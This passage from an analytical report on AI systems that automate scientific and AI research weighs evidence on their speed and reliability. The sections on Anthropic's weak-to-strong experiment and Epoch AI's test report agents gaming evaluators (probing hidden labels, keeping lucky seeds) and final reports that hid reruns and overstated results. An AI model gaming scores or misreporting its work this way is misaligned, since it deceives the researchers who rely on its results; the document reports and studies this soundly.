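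Beel and colleagues expected reputable conferences and journals to reject all seven papers, so their estimate of how fast the system produces papers applies only to weak ones.

### A tree of experiments

Version 2, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), writes its own starting code, so it doesn't need a template for each topic. It also replaces the single line of experiments with a tree search adapted from the AIDE scaffold. Each node of the tree is one experiment with its plan, code, results and figures.

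The system runs each new node's code and marks the node as buggy if the code crashes. A model that can read images then checks the figures, and the system also marks the node as buggy if labels are unclear or plots are misleading. Next, the system picks several nodes to extend in parallel. It sometimes picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it picks the working node that a language model considers most promising.

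The search has four stages:

1. Build a working prototype.
2. Tune its settings and try it on at least two datasets.
3. Run the main experiments.
4. Remove parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter.

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats the selected experiments with different random seeds, so the paper can report average results and how much they vary.

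This lets experiments within a stage run in parallel, but the stages still run one after another. Suppose each of the four stages contains 12 one-hour experiments. Running them one at a time would take 48 hours, while running four at a time could take 12. Even with unlimited machines, the total could not fall below four hours, because each stage starts from the best experiment of the previous one.

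*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs took from several hours to more than 15. The experiments in one AI-Scientist-v2 run cost about $15 to $20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a page in the software directory SourcePulse.

The evaluator is again the weak point. A language model evaluates the results, the training curves and the quality of the plots, whereas a circle-packing program has one exact score. If the model evaluates them poorly, even a wide tree search can carry the wrong experiment into the next stage.

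### Three papers sent to a workshop

In 2025, Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers written by version 2 of The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", with the organisers' permission. The workshop was about the limits of deep learning and welcomed negative results. It reviewed 43 papers in all. The reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

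One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45%. The other two scored below the threshold. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any paper that passed review and did so, though the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. In March 2026, *Nature* published the team's account of the whole project, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

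No one edited the papers, but the team picked three of the roughly forty ideas the system produced. The system then ran the full pipeline several times on each idea, and the team picked the best paper from each set. This is best-of-n selection with human judges, so the result doesn't show how good the system's typical paper was. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether at least one paper could pass, not how often papers would pass.

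The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, and on average about two would be. One acceptance in three is therefore weak evidence of skill. It isn't evidence of unusually poor work either, since three papers with those odds would have at most one acceptance 22% of the time.

### What the reviewers didn't see

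The successful paper was about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts, the way someone who understands 2 + 3 and 4 × 5 can work out (2 + 3) × 5. The system tried to encourage this by penalising large changes in the network's internal representation from one step to the next. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made results worse. The plan included translation between real languages, but the final paper tested only artificial arithmetic problems.

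The team inspected the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A network can memorize repeated examples, so this test can't reliably measure how well it handles new ones. The team also found a misread graph and a result that contradicted the paper's conclusion.

Yamada and colleagues printed two of the three reviews, with the reviewers' permission. Both reviewers praised the negative result and asked for broader experiments, but neither mentioned the overlap. One gave a confidence rating of 2, which on the workshop's scale means the reviewer may well have misunderstood central parts of the paper.

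The reviewers judged whether each short paper was clear and worth discussing, as workshops usually ask them to do. Checking whether a paper's result is reliable means reading the code and rerunning experiments, which the team describes as time-intensive in its workshop abstract for *The AI Scientist-v2*. The team thought one of the three papers was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

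### Newer models and longer searches

In the *Nature* paper, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with language models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models produced papers with higher scores. Running more experiments in the tree also raised the scores.

The scores came from an updated version of the automated reviewer, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini. On papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, it reached a balanced accuracy of 66% but accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected. The reviewer scores the finished paper, so some of the rise could come from better writing. Each model's average covers only three or six papers. Still, the upward trend is much too strong to be chance. Since the newest models in this comparison are more than a year old, current models would probably make fewer of the coding errors that Beel found.

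### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist originally focused on the early part of research. A scientist describes a problem, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with proposals for testing them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes separate agents that generate, review and rank hypotheses. An evolution agent then refines the leading hypotheses and sends them back for another round. A meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents.

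The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Two hypotheses meet in a debate, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. In the usual formula, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

In Elo, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another wins about 76% of debates between them. An unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one. With 100 hypotheses there are 4,950 possible pairs, but Elo can rank the hypotheses roughly without a debate for every pair.

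The tournament lets the system evolve hypotheses without a numerical evaluator, but its ratings only measure which hypotheses the judging model prefers, so laboratory experiments are still needed to find out which are true. If the model overlooks the same practical problem in every debate, more debates will make the ranking more stable without making it more accurate.

### Two days and most of a decade

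The best-known example of how Co-Scientist could save time comes from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread their resistance. In 2024, before the team published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations. The first matched the team's own explanation that these bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that having this idea at the start would have saved the team years.

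The team spent the decade both coming up with the hypothesis and proving it, while Co-Scientist took two days only to suggest it. Penadés would still have had to run the experiments that convinced him it was right. If finding the idea had taken three of nine years, and necessary experiments the other six, getting the idea instantly would have made the project 1.5 times as fast.

The description of the problem also came from someone who knew the answer, and he may have included only the observations that mattered. Choosing those is harder at the beginning of a project. This is a single success, reported by the company that built the system. A fair estimate would have to cover many open problems, including those where a wrong first suggestion delayed a laboratory by months.

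Gary Peltz of Stanford University made a more direct comparison. He was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and picked two himself while Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's reduced scarring and also helped the cells regenerate. This is encouraging, but it involves only five drugs. If two of the five work, randomly splitting them into groups of two and three would put both in the group of three 30% of the time.

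In a similar test on acute myeloid leukaemia, experts chose five of the system's 30 top-ranked drug proposals, and three of the five killed cancer cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system, with expert guidance, proposed candidates that worked in cells. Finding out whether the drugs help patients takes much longer.

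In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published the Co-Scientist research in *Nature* and began opening the system to individual researchers. That should let people outside the company count its failures as well.

### From proposals to laboratory equipment

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) presents an extended Co-Scientist that also plans experiments, works with laboratory equipment and writes papers. Schmidgall and colleagues tested it in three fields.

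In materials science, the goal was a safer way to make an MXene, a very thin layered material usually made by hazardous etching. Co-Scientist designed a recipe for a semi-automated reactor that builds materials from hot gases. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the target, but further tests have to confirm its atomic structure. The work took 25 rounds of human feedback, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

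If each of those rounds needed a one-day reactor run, the work would take at least 25 days, however quickly the system wrote the recipes. In a second experiment, Co-Scientist adapted recipes for three semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and each semiconductor grew as a single layer at the first attempt. Succeeding the first time avoids the extra reactor runs a specialist would otherwise have needed, which probably saves far more time than writing the recipe faster.

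In biology, the system used a few images to predict the patterns that engineered *E. coli* form as they spread at different doses of a chemical. The predictions matched measurements that the laboratory hadn't published, so the system could not have copied them from the literature. In computer science, it designed a method for organising model calls that beat six leading models on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Doctors who didn't know which system had written each answer also found less potential for harm in this method's answers.

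TechFeed reports that people led the materials work and shared the biology work with the system, which did the computer-science work entirely on its own. People were least involved where the whole test could run on a computer.

Schmidgall and colleagues also had 30 experts write 450 double-blind reviews of papers the system produced. The experts found fewer invented claims and less plagiarism when the system used extra modules designed to prevent them. This is a better test than a single workshop because it compares the same system with and without those modules, but it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions were true.

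### Scientific software with a score

Some parts of science have a numerical evaluator. For example, a program that predicts the activity of a zebrafish's brain cells can be scored against recordings of that activity. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents ERA, a Google system built for such tasks. A language model writes and rewrites a program, and a tree search uses each version's quality score to decide which versions to develop further.

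*Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) reports expert-level results on six problems. Besides the zebrafish task, Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on analysing geographical data, forecasting time series and calculating difficult integrals. ERA reached expert level when it explored research ideas from outside sources and combined them.

ERA is closer to AlphaEvolve than to the AI Scientist. People have already chosen the task and the measure, so the search can try many programs without waiting for a reviewer to judge whether a question is interesting or an explanation convincing. As usual, a program may fit the test data too well, so scientists need fresh data for the final check.

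A better prediction also doesn't explain the phenomenon, and writing software may be only a small part of a project. The gain is larger in fields where accurate forecasts are the goal, because the score measures nearly everything the user wants.

### Tests that take weeks

The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, Ada Fang and three others, 2026) explains why methods that work in mathematics don't carry over easily to biology. Checking a candidate in mathematics or program search costs almost nothing and often gives an immediate answer, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

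Slow tests limit how many successive improvements a system can make in a given time. A chain of 15 improvements, like the one behind AlphaEvolve's matrix method, would take 30 weeks if each improvement needed a two-week test on cells. Google DeepMind and other organisations are investing in automated laboratories, but as *Conjecture Machines* points out, these suit only some fields, and they don't make cells grow faster.

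Slow or expensive tests limit how much a laboratory gains from generating more hypotheses. A laboratory that can test five compounds every two weeks needs 40 weeks to test a list of 100, and adding another thousand compounds to the list doesn't help. If a better ranking moves the first effective compound from 40th place to fifth, the laboratory finds it after two weeks instead of 16. A system like Co-Scientist therefore helps a laboratory most by putting good candidates near the top, and the number of hypotheses it generates matters much less.

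When a test is only partly informative, a positive result can still be wrong. Suppose 10% of the drugs on a list would help patients. If 80% of those drugs and 20% of the others pass a cell test, only about 31% of the drugs that pass would help patients. The laboratory then needs further tests, which are usually slower and more expensive.

### More papers and faster progress

The AI Scientist makes it faster to produce a paper. But a paper contributes to research only if other people can rely on it, and that requires checking. Suppose a pipeline takes 3.5 hours of human work per paper, as in Beel's test, and an expert then spends ten hours checking the code and results. If one paper in ten is sound, each sound paper takes 135 hours of human work.

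Halving the 3.5 hours would reduce that total by only 13%, while doubling the share of sound papers would reduce it by 50%. So at this stage, more reliable experiments and better judgement about which ideas to pursue would save much more time than faster writing.

If authors don't check these papers, reviewers have to. Reviewing a hundred papers, with three reviewers each spending three hours per paper, takes 900 hours, or more than 22 weeks of full-time work. One machine running version 1 could produce that many papers in less than two days. Lu and colleagues themselves warn in *Nature* that such systems could overwhelm peer review and add noise to the literature.

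A larger number of papers can also cover a smaller range of questions. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *NatureBench* (2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans found that AI tools increase scientists' individual impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole. The finding covers AI tools in general and may not hold for automated pipelines. But these pipelines could have a similar effect if many groups use the same few language models to choose their ideas, because the models may keep generating the same ones.

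## Can agents do machine-learning research when no ready score exists?

Machine-learning experiments can all run on a computer, so agents face fewer practical obstacles in this field than in biology. RE-Bench and MLE-bench give the agent an exact score for each task. Most research questions have no such score, so the agent must decide which experiments would answer the question and what the results mean.

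### Tuning a small model

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a short loop for improving a small language model. An agent edits the training code, trains the model and uses the result to choose its next edit. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The loop reached a score of about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials on one graphics chip.

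*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary optimisers would do as well. The study took 14 settings from the training script, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. Each of nine methods had 24 hours of training time on one chip, at five minutes per trial, and ran three times. The starting settings scored 0.991. The table shows some of the results, including runs with a stronger language model.

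| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE (ordinary optimiser) | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (ordinary optimiser) | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
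| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

TPE estimates which settings tend to go with good scores. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving it towards the best results. Ferreira and colleagues' Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. On 30% of trials, the model receives CMA-ES's internal state and may replace the optimiser's suggestion.

Centaur with Opus 4.6 scored best, but with only three runs per method, its lead over TPE is uncertain. TPE beat the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between runs, so those two were level. With the smaller Qwen model, the code-editing agent was clearly behind. The ordinary optimisers reached similar scores about four times as fast, even though the 24 hours excluded the time the language models took to reply.

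The weak step was choosing the next experiment. The agent that could only choose settings tried ones close to its starting point and did worse than random search. Two other methods based on language models were given every earlier result, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, about the same share as with random settings.

More parallel runs would not have helped the agent that chose settings much. Its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0002, so if they follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs would score about 0.990. Scores for the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 varied much more, and the best of ten runs should score about 0.973, compared with 0.974 for the best of ten TPE runs. These estimates are rough because each standard deviation comes from three runs.

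### Hundreds of ideas with a fixed score

Most work in autoresearch consists of adjusting an existing program. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the freer task of proposing research ideas in ordinary language. An automatic system then wrote the code, ran it and returned a score.

For each idea, the system has a language model write ten versions of the code change in parallel. If a version doesn't fit the existing program, the model gets the error and can revise that version up to twice. A scheduler then sends the first usable version to a free machine.

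Si and colleagues used two tasks. The first was to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. The second was to improve GRPO, a standard method that trains a model by rewarding correct answers, so that a small model would solve more mathematics problems. The search ran for ten rounds. Each round after the first included both variants of ideas that had beaten the starting program and completely new ideas.

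| Task | Starting program | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Mathematics problems solved | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The human results come from a public contest for the first task and from students in a Stanford course for the second. The search beat the best student by only 0.6 points, and both results were the best of many attempts on the same questions. The best human program still trained more than nine times as fast as the search's.

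Implementation was mostly reliable. When Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented their own ideas for the training-time task, more than 90% of the ideas produced a valid result. But on the mathematics task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas worked when Sonnet wrote the code and only 42% when GPT-5 did.

Sonnet found its 69.4% method early in the search, mostly by tuning a simplified version of GRPO, and then stopped improving. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Opus kept finding better programs as the search continued.

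The search on the training-time task tested 800 ideas, each with 25 minutes of training. Testing them one at a time would take about 14 days, while ten rounds of 80 simultaneous tests need little more than four hours of training. One large batch would have been faster but given a worse result. With GPT-5, three rounds of 80 ideas clearly beat 240 independent ideas.

Si and colleagues also used the scores to train a model that proposes ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea didn't, because the model learned to propose a few simple changes that were easy to carry out. The ideas became too similar to be useful for research, where one very good idea is worth more than many decent ones.

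These experiments used models from 2025, so newer ones may level off later. During development, the researchers also had to change the evaluator to keep the fixed score valid, because several programs let the language model see the words it was supposed to predict.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic's 2026 experiment was about an open problem in AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without being able to check every answer. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong.

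Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered 0.75 of the gap. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion.

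Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, each in its own workspace, and shared findings and code with one another. Their best method recovered 0.97, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The difference is large, but the people and the agents didn't do the same job. The people tuned published methods, while the agents started with the people's code and could invent new methods. The agents also worked longer. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The experiment shows that the agents found a much better method for this test, but it gives only a rough idea of how long people would have needed.

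People also contributed the starting directions. Nine agents that each received a different, deliberately vague direction improved faster and ended with better results than nine that received none. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially training the student on its own predictions. Asking Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance worked much worse, partly because many of those ideas were also similar.

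During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a fixed sequence of steps. Agents that chose their own steps often tested an assumption with an experiment that needed little compute before starting a full training run. When an idea failed, they could also read the training log and fix a bad setting, whereas an evolutionary search that uses only the final score might drop the idea. The researchers didn't test these observations at full scale.

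### How the agents gamed the score

The agents could submit predictions to the evaluator as often as they liked. Some agents worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a test of n yes-or-no questions, this method reveals every label in n + 1 submissions if the score is precise enough. These agents used it on the five questions they were least sure of.

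The agents also trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to perform best and used it to train the next generation. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On the programming data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. These last two shortcuts avoid the problem of learning from a weak teacher.

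The researchers had not predicted these exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same exploits.

Results on new data test a method better than its original score does. Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method beat the human-tuned methods on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model already being fairly good at the task.

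The researchers also tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, on Anthropic's own training system. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's judgements too simply. This was not the winning method, so it is still unclear whether the winner, which had recovered 0.97 of the gap, would help at that scale.

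The agents succeeded at inventing and implementing methods. Interpreting the results was the weak step, because a high score could come from a useful method, a lucky run or an exploit. More agents would find both better scores and exploits sooner.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. The length of each experiment makes that difficult. The same 800 hours spread over 1,000 agents would give each agent 48 minutes, but a single training run in this project could take nearly two hours. Ten such runs in sequence would take up to 20 hours, no matter how many agents were available. The saving in human time could still be large if each method worked on new tasks without much checking.

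### Rediscovering a human method

A method can score well by tuning or recombining known techniques. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something comparable to a recent human discovery (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

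The comparison was SDPO, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that followed the task's rules achieved 15% of the gain, and Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

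Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

More parallel runs would make this problem worse, because the best of many runs can look good by chance even when the method is useless. A fresh test of the chosen model removes this false gain, but someone has to require the test and fund it.

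Coming up with the method was only part of the difficulty. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, also fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the published gain even when researchers gave it the text of the paper.

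The agents therefore lacked the idea in the first test and failed at implementation in the later ones. More independent attempts might help with implementation, because a score can show which version works. They would help with invention only if the model sometimes produces a good new idea, and a test built around one human discovery can't measure how often that happens.

Fable 5's result may also understate what the model could do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. If that limit applied in Epoch AI's test, it may partly explain the model's failure there.

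### Promising ideas after 100 hours of work

Without a score, a researcher has to judge which ideas are worth testing. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how reliable such judgements are once the ideas are tested. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea from either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human expert, without saying which. Each researcher ran the experiments, which took 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

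Reviewers had already scored the same ideas before anyone tested them. All scores are out of 10.

| Measure | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas and ended behind them on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final gap is less certain. It is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each project counts once. Counting each project once is safer, because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

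Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see its results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. Some AI plans were also impractical. Six called for people to rate the outputs, which the researchers carrying them out replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Excluding those six projects didn't change the conclusion.

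The problem was therefore the ideas themselves and people's limited ability to judge them before testing. For most measures, scores before and after testing were only weakly related, which limits the benefit of generating more ideas. If early scores and final quality both follow bell curves with correlation r, picking the top-rated of n ideas raises expected quality by r·a(n) standard deviations, where a(n) is the same factor as in best-of-n. For 100 ideas, the gain is 2.5 standard deviations with perfect judgement and 0.25 with a correlation of 0.1.

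Testing every idea avoids this problem, but 100 ideas at 103 hours each would take more than 10,000 hours of expert work. The automatic system of 2026 greatly reduces that work for problems with a fixed score, but not for those where experts have to judge the result.

The 2025 study covered only new ways of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and newer ones may produce better ideas. The warning about judging untested ideas will probably stay relevant longer, since the early reviewers were human experts.

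### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis's team tested agents without a ready score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data differ from the training data of a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 with up to $3,000 of model calls, separate credit for GPUs and full internet access. The researchers originally set a limit of five days and later added a sixth.

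The agents did nearly all the engineering alone. They read the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the scaffold and ask for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The authors gave the persona paper 2 and the paper on changing data 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The problems began when the agents chose experiments. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped those ideas when the first results were poor. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

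The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model could help. Kirgis and colleagues quote one of the human authors, Viet Nguyen, who called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent's poor choice of experiments led it to misinterpret the results, since a few failed detectors don't show that every detector would fail.

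Both agents sent their drafts to automatic reviewers many times. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance and flagged many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although each had spent less than half of its budget for model calls.

Kirgis and colleagues found no serious attempt to game the reviews. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and reported negative results. In Epoch AI's test, where agents had a score to improve, they cheated. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the score may not have caused the cheating, but agents also gamed the score in Anthropic's experiment.

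A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, had similar problems. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a dataset with real changes in the data, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it found nothing new.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Those biases matter less because the papers are so weak. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

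Two questions are a very small sample. If every attempt had the same chance of success, two failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The low scores and repeated mistakes make such a high rate unlikely, but they don't show whether the rate is closer to 1% or 10%. The chance of getting at least one acceptable paper from 20 independent attempts would be 18% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one.

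Parallel work could address one of the faults. If several agents each had to pursue a different approach for a fixed time, they would be less likely to abandon every approach within a few hours. Anthropic's agents benefited from having separate directions. Assigning separate directions wouldn't make small experiments larger or teach an agent what counts as convincing evidence, so all the agents could still fail for the same reason.

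Someone would also have to recognise the good paper. The automatic reviewers mostly rejected these drafts, but both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would accept a good one. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. If 20 agents working in parallel each wrote a paper in six days, and an expert needed two days to check each paper, checking them all would take 40 working days.

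## Use inside companies and the pace of AI research

Companies use these systems for work their own engineers would otherwise do, and they can measure the results. Google has published the most figures on evolutionary search. OpenAI and Anthropic have released evidence on whether AI speeds up their research as a whole.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to four parts of Google's computing system. One was Borg, the program that assigns each incoming job to a machine. When a machine runs out of memory, any processors still free on it go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved Borg's rule for ranking the machines with enough room for a job.

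Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the highest score. The last two terms do the least damage when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources evenly.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would leave a lot of memory with few processors to use it. A machine with 20 processors and 80 GB free has the highest score, −2.2, so the job goes there.

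AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and tested candidates in a simulator of past workloads. Google checked the best candidate on more recent workloads and then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment showed that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity. This is unusually good evidence because the baseline was a working rule and the gain held up outside the simulator. The new rule was also safe to try because Borg uses it only to rank machines that can run the job.

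The second task was to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main language model. The kernel splits each large multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the block size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for the final test. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

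A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time. If that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. This is an inference, since Novikov and colleagues don't give the share. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also cut kernel optimisation from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. That time saving brings a new model forward only if training would otherwise have waited for the kernel. If Google could have started a 100-day training run with the old kernel, using the faster one would finish the run one day sooner. The engineers would still have several months free for other work, which may be worth more than finishing training a day earlier.

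The value of the other two results is harder to judge. AlphaEvolve made one attention kernel 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster in a set-up that Google uses to run a language model on GPUs. Human experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's change may not have made the finished chip any better.

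### Later gains and their baselines

A May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues reports many more uses, some of them by Google Cloud customers. The table shows a selection.

| Use | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for what to keep in a fast memory cache | Two days of work instead of months | An earlier human effort |
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less unnecessary writing to storage | Its earlier rules |
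| Circuits for a quantum computer | One-tenth of the error | Circuits optimised by conventional methods |
| Klarna, training a large model | Twice as fast | Its earlier training speed |
| FM Logistic, planning routes | 10.4% more efficient | Heavily optimised earlier routes |
| Schrödinger, models of molecules | About four times as fast | No baseline given |

Only the cache result compares working times, and "months" is too vague to calculate a precise speed-up. The other results show better programs. The update doesn't explain who measured the customers' gains or how many attempts failed, and it describes itself as a collection of the most significant results. The scale can also be hard to judge from percentages. FM Logistic's 10.4% saving is just over 15,000 km a year, so the routes in question total only about 150,000 km a year.

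In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kind of encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it but is very slow. AlphaEvolve started from two well-optimised libraries and tested candidates on 100 TPUs. Within 24 hours, it made one central operation 2.5 times as fast and two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

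The largest of these gains came from three changes, which cut the time from 10 milliseconds to 7.8, then 6.3, then about 3.5 for the main part of the operation. The last change removed a conversion between number formats that the calculation didn't need. A single chip would have needed up to 100 days for the same testing, so running tests in parallel probably saved a lot of time. A programmer still has to review the winning code before it goes into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to check automatically that the new code does the same thing as the old, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

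More outside evidence should follow now that anyone can buy access to AlphaEvolve. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced the general release on 9 July, after a private preview that began in December 2025. It names BASF, JetBrains and Kinaxis among the early users but gives no figures for them.

Academic groups have used open-source systems on similar problems. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve to design algorithms for computer systems, including cloud and database transaction scheduling. In their own measurements, the best algorithms ran up to five times as fast as leading human designs or cut costs by up to half. The sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), extends the work to ten case studies and also uses GEPA and ShinkaEvolve.

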